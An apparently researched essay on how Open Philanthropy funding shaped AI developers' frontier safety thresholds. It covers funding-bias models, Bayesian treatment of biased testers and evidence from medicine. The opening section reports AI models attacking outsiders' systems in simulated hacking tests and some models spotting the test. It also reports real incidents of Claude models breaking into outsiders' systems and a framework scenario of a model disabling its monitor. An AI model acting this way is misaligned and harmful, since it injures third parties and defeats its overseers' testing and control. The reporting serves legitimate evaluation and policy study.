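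The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to attack an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
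| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it found no way to succeed. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead.

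These percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the scenarios began with a hard hacking task and a record of failed attempts, which make misbehavior more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare serious cases are elsewhere. The company found four incidents in which Claude models had got into outsiders' systems during tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as severe. In most of those records, the model probably had no chance to attack anyone, so four in 481 million would greatly understate the risk from an agent that did. Anthropic's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four incidents.

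Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its surroundings were fake, so its attacks may not show what it would do on the real internet. The researchers still advise testers to take such attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 had also said in July that its target was simulated when it was a real person.

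## Would the thresholds look different without this money?

Nearly all the companies and governments that had no need of Open Philanthropy's grants chose to cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rather fewer chose autonomy. The biology and cyber thresholds would therefore probably exist without the money, while the autonomy thresholds might have come later or covered less. This comparison is only a rough guide to what would have happened in 2023 without Open Philanthropy, because most of these organisations could read the first frameworks before they wrote their own, and some had help from METR.

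### Which dangers did others choose?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Of the nine besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eight cover biological weapons, eight cover cyberattacks in some form, and five cover autonomy.

Meta's first framework had no autonomy category. It covered cyber, chemical and biological threats, and treated automated AI research only as a possible way to strengthen a model's other abilities. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control, meaning that people can't direct, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. In one of the framework's scenarios, a model disables the software that monitors it. In another, new abilities emerge faster than the company can test for them.

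Microsoft's first thresholds, in February 2025, covered weapons, cyber and "advanced autonomy", which it measures by how much work a model can do alone. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Amazon chose weapons, cyber and automated AI research, and Amazon employees Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model for the same three. The chipmaker NVIDIA has no separate autonomy category, but its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* uses a model's autonomy to help determine the model's overall risk score.

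Unlike the others, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons or autonomy.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The lab's first assessment under the framework, the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covered seven areas, including cyber, biology and uncontrolled AI research. The February 2026 edition covers five and leaves out biology. This change in testing doesn't show that the lab had stopped worrying about bioweapons.

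The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The Trump administration included its own list of national-security risks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It assigned testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration had formed from Biden's AI Safety Institute that June. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, but didn't list loss of control among the national-security risks.

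| Framework or plan | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, first version | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Meta, second version | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Only in the risk score | Persuasion, discrimination |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Yes | Yes | No | |
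| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Cohere | No | Malware, insecure code | No | Discrimination, child sexual exploitation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persuasion, deception |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Trump's AI Action Plan | Yes | Yes | No | |

David Sacks was one of three officials who signed the Action Plan, about two months after he said on All-In that Anthropic's bioweapon example had been discredited. He had never ruled out the danger, so signing the plan didn't contradict his earlier remark. But the administration blamed effective altruists for fears about AI and had no wish to please Open Philanthropy, and it still chose to test AI models for biological and cyber risks.

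Its choice wasn't completely independent, because the testing centre inherited work from the AI Safety Institute, where Paul Christiano had been head of AI safety.

### Did they agree, or did they copy?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, compared the published biological thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It described them as slight variations on one core threshold, whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise. Companies might have arrived at this threshold separately, or they might have adapted it from Anthropic's policy with minor changes in wording.

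METR encouraged the borrowing. Chris Painter of METR said in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, that many people had built on METR's original request to companies. METR also offers, in *Published company policies*, to support developers working on their own policies. At least one company accepted such an offer, since Amazon thanks METR in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for feedback during the drafting.

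METR has also published documents that a company can copy. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in template for developers whose models are some way behind the best. It already lists three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company can add others, and it fills in the exact definitions and the test scores that would trigger closer examination. A developer in a hurry would end up with METR's categories and levels it had set itself, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2023.

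A more detailed template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), does suggest levels. A model would reach the cyber level if it could solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. It would reach the level for AI research if it could complete eight-hour machine-learning projects at the same success rate, or if it could more than double the speed of researchers' work. METR describes both documents as illustrative, not as recommendations. It took the August 2025 text mainly from the EU code, so influence runs in more than one direction.

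Other groups that Open Philanthropy funded contributed too. Microsoft uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting model weights. NVIDIA cites a paper on risk thresholds by GovAI researchers. Elon Musk's xAI worked with SecureBio to build its test of dangerous biology and chemistry questions.

Some borrowing had nothing to do with these groups. Meta includes a danger in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's criteria are nearly the same, so one company probably influenced the other.

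Regulation has since made the frameworks more alike. Microsoft explains in its change log that it added loss of control and manipulation after the EU finished its code and California and New York passed their laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, had already given Microsoft 25% for its coverage of known risks, partly because the company hadn't properly justified leaving out loss of control and persuasion. Even Cohere has signed the EU code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so it has agreed to assess risks that its own framework omits.

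The code also has some connection to the network. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper on dangerous abilities, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was vice-chair of another.

The agreement among the twelve frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the frameworks draw on one another. The later decisions to add loss of control are especially weak evidence, because by then companies were responding to laws modelled partly on the first frameworks.

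But copying can't explain everything, because the companies copied selectively. In 2023 METR used self-replication as one of its two main examples of a dangerous ability. By December 2025 only one of the twelve developers, the coding start-up Magic, still listed it as a separate threat model. G42 and NVIDIA had access to the same examples but set no autonomy threshold.

The threshold levels vary more than the categories. Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now mostly asks whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, which is a much easier condition to meet. xAI's biological threshold requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, so it measures how well the safeguards work rather than what the model is able to do. If METR's backers wanted to control where companies set their thresholds, these differences suggest they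 had little success.

### How grants can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Copying explains how a list of dangers spreads, but not why so many people were working on those dangers in the first place. Grants could have influenced what people worked on, even if every researcher was honest.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers of science Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to show how a funder can influence a field's results without interfering in anyone's research. The funder looks for researchers whose usual methods tend to give the results it likes, and pays them. This works only if researchers already use different methods for their own good reasons and the profession rewards people who produce a lot of work.

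Their medical case concerned a class of heart drugs. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) retells the case and explains that the industry changed what researchers normally did by funding one type of study and not another.

Suppose 100 researchers are studying whether AI helps amateurs make bioweapons. Half use written tests, which find a serious danger 80% of the time, and half run laboratory trials, which find one 20% of the time. If each researcher publishes one paper a year, 50 of the year's 100 papers (40 + 10) report a serious danger.

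Now a worried donor gives grants to the researchers who use written tests, so each can publish two papers a year. The field produces 100 papers based on written tests and 50 based on laboratory trials. Of these, 80 of the written-test papers and 10 of the laboratory papers report a danger, or 60% of the total.

The grants also affect who comes next. Productive researchers get better jobs and train more students, so suppose the next 100 researchers choose their methods in proportion to the papers already published. About 67 will use written tests and 33 will run laboratory trials. If the donor keeps paying for written tests, the shift continues:

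| Generation | Researchers using written tests | Researchers running laboratory trials | Papers based on written tests | Papers reporting a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| First | 50 | 50 | 67% | 60% |
| Second | 67 | 33 | 80% | 68% |
| Third | 80 | 20 | 89% | 73% |

Nobody has lied, hidden a result or changed a method to please the donor, and AI is as dangerous as it was at the start. A neutral donor wouldn't necessarily help. If it funded researchers in proportion to their past papers, two thirds of its first-generation grants would go to those who use written tests. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions.

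The example doesn't settle which method is better. If written tests were the more accurate ones, the donor would have improved the field.

Open Philanthropy selected the questions, but it doesn't seem to have selected for alarming answers in biology, since a group it funded produced RAND's null result. If the two groups in the example studied catastrophes and discrimination, the same arithmetic would apply. After a few rounds of grants, a company looking for advice on AI risk would find many more experts on catastrophes than on discrimination.

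*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the model to technology companies and adds a related tactic, "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for real and even important research that draws attention away from the harm its product does. Cigarette and soft-drink makers have an obvious reason to do this. An AI company has a similar one, since research on future bioweapons doesn't interfere with anything it sells today. Open Philanthropy has no product to protect, although its main donor owns shares in Anthropic.

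The model fits the non-profits that relied on Open Philanthropy much better than it fits the companies. The staff who set the thresholds worked for companies with far larger budgets, and a grant-maker couldn't decide who got promoted there. But it could affect whom the staff had studied with, what they had read and which consultants they could call.

### What people in Washington described

Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, ran the fellowship programme. Senator Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside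 nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Industrial selection might begin this way, with a mild preference when fellows are chosen and no instructions afterwards.

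Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Congress didn't write the thresholds, and Anthropic had published its first policy a month before the article appeared. Critics in the article were worried about licensing, which would require companies to get a government permit to develop advanced AI. Jeff Alstott of RAND had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed the idea. People in the network evidently disagreed about policy, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

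In an article Politico published that December, two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise biological risk. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from effective-altruist groups that funded their organisations. Another researcher, who feared losing funding, said the field had skipped the question of whether there was a risk at all.

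Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other topics, explicitly to win future Open Philanthropy grants. A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Alexander Berger said people had called Open Philanthropy's pandemic work speculative until COVID-19 arrived.

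Under industrial selection, researchers keep doing what they would have done anyway. Connell describes a stronger effect, in which she says people changed their subjects to suit the donor. This is one person's account, and her former employer disputes the general picture. None of these researchers claimed that anyone had asked them to change a finding, but their fear matters because people who worry about their grants may keep quiet without being told to. If enough doubters did so in 2023, companies could have mistaken their silence for agreement.

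In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, outside researchers Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an AI safety community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that ideas from effective altruism are foundational to this community and that its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

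This helps to explain how someone at OpenAI and someone at RAND could independently arrive at the same list of dangers. It also makes the effect of the money hard to isolate, because a forum post costs almost nothing and many of the people involved would have held the same views without a grant.

### The dangers that got no threshold

Critics who study AI's current harms would have started with a different list of harms. Deborah Raji wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Others have emphasised harms to workers, such as job losses, automated surveillance and low pay for people who label training data.

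Some of these would fit awkwardly into a capability threshold. A crude program that sorts job applications can discriminate, and a more capable model might discriminate less, so the threshold would have to apply to results instead. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb like this for hiring in 1978. They treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. Under a similar threshold for AI, if a model recommended 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio would be 35/50 = 70%, and the developer would have to fix the model or withdraw it from hiring.

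A threshold for job losses is easier to imagine because AI companies already have something similar. Anthropic's earlier policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A similar threshold could cover call-centre staff or translators, with a requirement that the developer warn governments in advance. The companies measure whether AI can replace AI researchers because they fear runaway progress, and they have set no equivalent threshold for other jobs.

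A few companies did include current harms. NVIDIA covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere covers discrimination and child sexual exploitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a minority of frameworks include such categories. Cohere and NVIDIA sell mainly to other businesses, which can be sued over a discriminatory system, so their customers may have cared more about discrimination than the public does.

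The White House commitments covered bias and discrimination, but Anthropic left both out of its thresholds two months later. This is the clearest case where people close to effective altruism could have narrowed the list.

But the companies had a strong reason of their own to narrow the range of harms their thresholds cover. A discrimination threshold would apply to products they were already selling, whereas a bioweapon threshold would barely restrict them until they had a much more capable model. Meta, which has no comparable ties to the movement, uses criteria that exclude most current harms. Discrimination doesn't meet them because it isn't "net new", and job losses don't because they happen gradually. Meta and Microsoft both say they handle such problems through other safety processes.

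If Open Philanthropy had never existed, AI companies would probably still have kept discrimination and job losses out of these documents. More money for Raji's side might have changed the laws, though. California's legislators chose to regulate catastrophes in SB 53, and better-funded critics might have persuaded them to require thresholds for discrimination as well. Raji told Politico that her loose alliance of civil-rights groups and researchers was far less organised than the other camp, and the economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, called the funding "overwhelmingly lopsided".

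### Biology, cyber and autonomy without the grants

The biological threshold would almost certainly exist. Governments had worried about amateur bioweapons for years, and in early 2023 Anthropic was paying Gryphon to look for the danger. Without the grants, though, companies would have had fewer public tests and fewer outside specialists. A company that follows METR's template might have measured the danger anyway, but it may do so with LAB-Bench, which the donors helped pay for. No one knows whether the threshold would also have been less strict.

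The money made hardly any difference to the cyber thresholds. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These companies run some of the world's largest computer networks and deal with hackers every day. Without Cybench, someone else could have turned hacking competitions into a test, because the tasks already existed.

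Autonomy is the most likely exception, though the answer differs for its two main parts, automated AI research and loss of control. AI companies want to automate their own research, so they would have tracked how well models do it regardless of what donors thought. Treating success as a danger that calls for safeguards is a less obvious step, and people in and around effective altruism influenced it much more. They influenced the attention to loss of control even more. Trump's officials left it off their list of national-security risks, Meta at first had no threshold for it, and Microsoft added it after the new laws.

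Cancelling Open Philanthropy's grants alone might not have changed even the autonomy thresholds very much. METR's team had larger known backers in 2023, and Christiano and Barnes had both come from OpenAI. The thresholds would probably still have existed unless the movement's ideas and people had been missing as well as its largest donor. In that case, companies might not have taken loss of control seriously until something like the July 2026 incident.

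## Does the source of a threat model bear on whether it is right?

Who paid for a threat model doesn't determine whether it is right. But most people have to rely on others to tell them what AI models can do, and a source's interests are a good reason to trust it more or less. Funding matters most where outsiders can't check the evidence. The same standard applies to the critics, who also have money at stake.

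### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the error of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true. The philosopher Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Whether the position is right doesn't depend on her motive, and it wouldn't even if she had bravely given up campaign donations to take it. Similarly, whether an AI model can help an amateur make a bioweapon doesn't depend on who funded the paper on the subject.

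Klement thinks a belief's origin can still be evidence, though it supports a belief more easily than it refutes one. If someone believes that a cat is on the mat because they saw it from a few feet away in daylight, the belief is probably true. If they got the belief from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, learning this removes a reason to hold the belief but gives no reason to think it false, because the toy is right about half the time. The origin counts against a belief only if the source is wrong more often than right, like a teenager who is determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

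Critics, then, can't infer that a claim is false from Open Philanthropy's funding unless they show that the groups it funds are usually wrong. Sacks offered one example, the Claude output that he said had been discredited. Even if he was right about it, one example isn't enough to show that.

The origin of a belief matters more when someone uses that belief as evidence. Matthew Adelstein did this when he mentioned AI developers' own fears of extinction to Roytburg. The implied argument is that well-informed people wouldn't be so worried if there were nothing to worry about. That argument works only if the danger is the best explanation for their worry, so a critic can fairly offer a better one. Klement says such a reply isn't a fallacy, even when it looks like one.

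Andreessen offered several such explanations in his 2023 essay for a16z. He suggested that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their own work seem important, that others are paid to worry, and that AI risk has become a cult. If he's right, the number of worried experts is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. That wouldn't show that AI is safe, and it wouldn't weaken evidence that doesn't rest on opinion, such as a model's score on a hacking test. Adelstein was right that wealthy people's agreement about a risk isn't an argument against it, though their agreement is also weak evidence for the risk if money explains why they agree.

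### Why readers can't ignore the source

The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2013) point out in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* that most of what people know comes from teachers, news reports, books and friends. They compare two pieces of advice. In one, someone urges you to invest in their company, and someone else warns you that the person asking is a sociopath. The warning is highly relevant because you can't inspect the company's books. In the other, a doctor who smokes tells you to give up smoking. The doctor's habit is irrelevant because you already have good evidence that smoking is harmful.

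Someone reading about AI and bioweapons is usually in the investor's position. They can't run a laboratory trial, and nobody should give them the dangerous details.

An ad hominem argument attacks the person making a claim. Sacks's charge resembles the circumstantial type, which *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes as alleging "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias". Logic textbooks typically class it as a fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argued that many so-called fallacies can be weak or strong arguments depending on their content. For example, if a politician preaches about family life, it is a weak objection that he once argued with his wife and a stronger one that he cheats on her.

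The accusations about AI funding vary in the same way. We would learn very little from finding that a researcher had once attended an effective-altruist conference, but a great deal from finding that a donor had threatened to withdraw a grant over a reassuring result. No such threat has come to light.

Psychologists have also tested how people respond to these arguments. Frans van Eemeren and colleagues found that people judged various personal attacks to be unreasonable, especially in scientific discussions. Oaksford and Hahn instead measured how convincing people found the arguments. A mathematical model based on the reliability of the source predicted the answers very well, though they wanted more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) found that people are extremely sensitive to whether a personal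 attack is relevant evidence, and doubted that jurors could disregard a witness's bad character when told to.

These experiments show that people take the source into account, but they don't prove that people should. The argument that they should comes from probability theory.

### What is a biased tester's alarm worth?

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. If D means that the danger is real and A means that a tester has raised the alarm, the theorem is:

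P(D given A) = P(A given D) × P(D) / [P(A given D) × P(D) + P(A given not D) × P(not D)]

As an example of the rule, suppose 300 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous. Before any test, a model picked at random has a 30% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an independent tester raises the alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. That makes 240 correct alarms and 140 false ones, so an alarm should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 63%. The tester clears the other 620 models, of which 60 are dangerous, so an all-clear should lower the estimate to about 10%.

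A tester inclined to raise alarms, perhaps because a worried donor funds the work, might flag 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones, which makes 285 correct alarms and 420 false ones. An alarm from this tester raises the reader's belief that a model is dangerous only to 40% (285 out of 705). But the tester clears 295 models, of which 15 are dangerous, so an all-clear lowers that belief to 5%.

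| Tester | Alarm if the danger is real | Alarm if it isn't | Belief after an alarm | Belief after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Inclined to alarm | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

The biased tester's alarm is weaker evidence of danger, but it is still evidence. It would be worthless only if the tester raised the alarm equally often for safe and dangerous models, in which case the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. It would be reassuring only if the tester raised the alarm more often for safe models than for dangerous ones, as with the contrary teenager.

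When someone inclined to see danger reports finding none, readers should be more reassured than if a neutral tester had said so, because the result is more surprising. Open Philanthropy had donated heavily to RAND, so RAND's finding that chatbots didn't improve plans for a biological attack gets some extra weight.

The calculation also helps with the worry that many groups in one network raise the same alarm. If three biased testers run separate tests and all raise the alarm, the reader's belief should rise to 63%, the same as after one alarm from the independent tester. But if two of them are only repeating the first, it should stay at 40%. So it matters a lot whether the groups on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map collected their own evidence or cited one another's. Part of 1a3orn's complaint about the early bioweapons papers was that a long chain of citations led back to very few experiments.

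### How much does funding distort medical research?

The 95% and 60% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for groups that Open Philanthropy funds. The best measurements of a funding effect come from medicine, where researchers disclose who funded most published trials and there are enough trials to compare.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled this research in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. They included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that it worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about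 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (plausible range 1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The usual signs of poor research did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies.

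Some of the gap could arise without bias, if companies pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. But Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect. A funder can cause such a bias without faking data, by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded entirely by industry, compared with about 80% of those funded partly by industry. The most-cited trials aren't typical, though, because journals and readers pay more attention to successes.

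In the invented example, the biased tester raises 705 alarms against the independent tester's 380, almost 1.9 times as many. That is a much stronger bias than the ratio of 1.27 that Cochrane found. A tester who raised the alarm for 85% of dangerous models and 33% of safe ones would raise 486 alarms, for a ratio close to Cochrane's. An alarm from this tester would increase the reader's belief that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 52%. If funding affects AI research about as much as it affects drug trials, readers should discount an alarm from a funded group somewhat, but not ignore it.

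### Does it matter that the donors have nothing to sell?

The medical figures may not apply to Open Philanthropy. A drug company makes money from a false result if doctors believe it. A donor who wants to prevent disasters gains nothing from working on one that would never have happened, and wastes money that could have gone to preventing a real one. But a donor can hold a mistaken belief for decades without losing any income, and its staff may find it hard to admit that they have spent years on the wrong problem.

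Lisa Bero, one of Cochrane's reviewers, has warned against treating beliefs as a conflict of interest in the way that financial interests are. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with a lawsuit that a smoker brought against Imperial Tobacco. In 2005 a Scottish judge argued that the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to their research. If all judges reasoned this way, knowing a lot about a danger would disqualify people from speaking about it.

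Bero and Grundy suggest three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest. A conflict of interest must be removable in principle, should push results in a predictable direction, and can influence many people beyond the one who has it. Owning shares in a company meets all three criteria. A scientist's training or convictions usually don't, since nobody can give up their training and people hold strong convictions on both sides of most questions.

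By these rules, a researcher's fear of AI is an ordinary interest, but a grant from a worried donor looks a lot like a conflict of interest, partly because the researcher could turn it down. Any bias would probably be towards alarm, although Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic complicate this. A donor who funds dozens of groups can also spread one view very widely, which is why Bero and Grundy compare sponsorship to a megaphone. They were writing mainly about commercial sponsors, so this extends their argument.

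Most articles on the subject treat non-financial interests, including beliefs, as conflicts of interest. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that 198 of 206 articles supported this view and seven opposed it. The review counted opinions, though, and people who write about a possible problem tend to think it is real. *Understanding “interests”* notes that researchers have studied these conflicts less than financial ones, but that evidence that they cause problems is growing.

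Some of the best evidence comes from psychotherapy, where researchers often believe strongly in one treatment. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covered 240 trials in 30 groups. It compared trials by researchers who had developed the therapy, or had trained or supervised the therapists, with trials by researchers who had no such connection. The committed researchers reported odds ratios 1.31 times as large. If neutral researchers found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, committed ones would find that it multiplied them by about 2.6.

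That effect is roughly as strong as the effect of drug-company money, though the two ratios measure different things. It is also less certain, because the plausible range runs from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 1.66, and the difference went the other way in 12 of the 30 groups. The effect is not purely one of belief either, since the inventor of a therapy has a reputation and perhaps an income to protect.

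The effect was strongest, at 2.39, where the researchers had both invented the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. The nearest equivalent in AI is an organisation that designs a test, runs it and interprets the results, as METR does with its time horizons and Anthropic does with many of its own safety tests. A donor who only pays for the work is further removed.

People can also believe something because of the evidence. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that a therapist may prefer a treatment because earlier trials showed that it worked. Open Philanthropy's staff might likewise have started funding work on AI risk because the arguments persuaded them. A match between what a donor believes and what its researchers find is therefore weak evidence of bias unless there is other evidence of it.

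### When outsiders can check the evidence

Checking how therapists deliver a treatment seems to reduce bias. Dragioti and colleagues found a significant effect only in trials where nobody had assessed whether the therapists delivered the treatment as intended. In trials where someone had, the ratio was 0.99, or almost no difference. But there were only nine groups of those trials, too few to be sure that the checks had removed the bias.

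A current dispute in social science shows how open data can help researchers trace differences in results to choices of analysis. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The 158 researchers had first said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau traced about two thirds of the gap between the two sides to five choices about how to analyse the data.

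This finding is disputed, but if it holds, it would be strong evidence that beliefs shape results even when nobody profits. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) repeated the analysis and said that the finding depended on a coding error. They say the error effectively excluded 80 results from four teams that contradicted the theory, and that the effect was no longer significant once those results were restored. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions.

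It isn't clear who is right, but the two sides are arguing about 80 results and how to count them, so neither has to speculate about the other's politics. Anyone with the data and enough statistical training can decide for themselves.

Bayes' theorem explains why a warning's source matters less when readers can check the evidence. A tester's warning is useful as evidence about data the reader hasn't seen. Once the reader can see and understand the data, the warning adds almost nothing, so the tester's bias doesn't matter much. The doctor's smoking is irrelevant for the same reason.

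The evidence is easiest to check for the cyber thresholds, because anyone can run the tasks in Cybench, including a sceptic who distrusts Open Philanthropy. By contrast, Anthropic kept the details of its 2023 biology tests secret, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust the company. METR's reviews of Anthropic fall in between, because METR saw evidence that the public didn't.

Evidence about biological threats will probably never be as open as evidence about hacking, because publishing it in full could help an attacker. A government laboratory or a rival company could still repeat the tests in private and publish only whether it got the same result. Readers would then be trusting two organisations with different interests, which is better than trusting one.

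Open data can't reveal a study that the funder never published, or a question that nobody got a grant to ask. Funders can change a field's results by choosing which researchers to support, even if those researchers all share all their data.

The source of a judgment matters most when nobody can test the judgment yet. No experiment today can show whether a much more capable model would try to escape human control, or how likely a catastrophe is over the next decade. Readers have only experts' estimates and the arguments behind them, so it is fair to ask who chose the experts. But distrusting an estimate only returns readers to what they believed before they heard it, which was 30% in the invented example. A critic who wants people to dismiss the danger has to give them a separate reason to think it is small.

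### The critics' own money

Sacks and Andreessen also ask the public to trust their judgment, and both have a financial interest in AI. Sacks has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as having "extensive AI and crypto investments" and steering Trump's AI policy to the industry's benefit. The Revolving Door Project is a watchdog that opposes corporate influence on government, so it is not a neutral source on him.

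Andreessen co-founded and runs a16z, which invests in many AI companies. Johnston (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy. It helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It also successfully pushed for an executive order meant to undermine state AI laws, and some of its former partners took important government jobs. The firm didn't respond to Johnston's request for comment.

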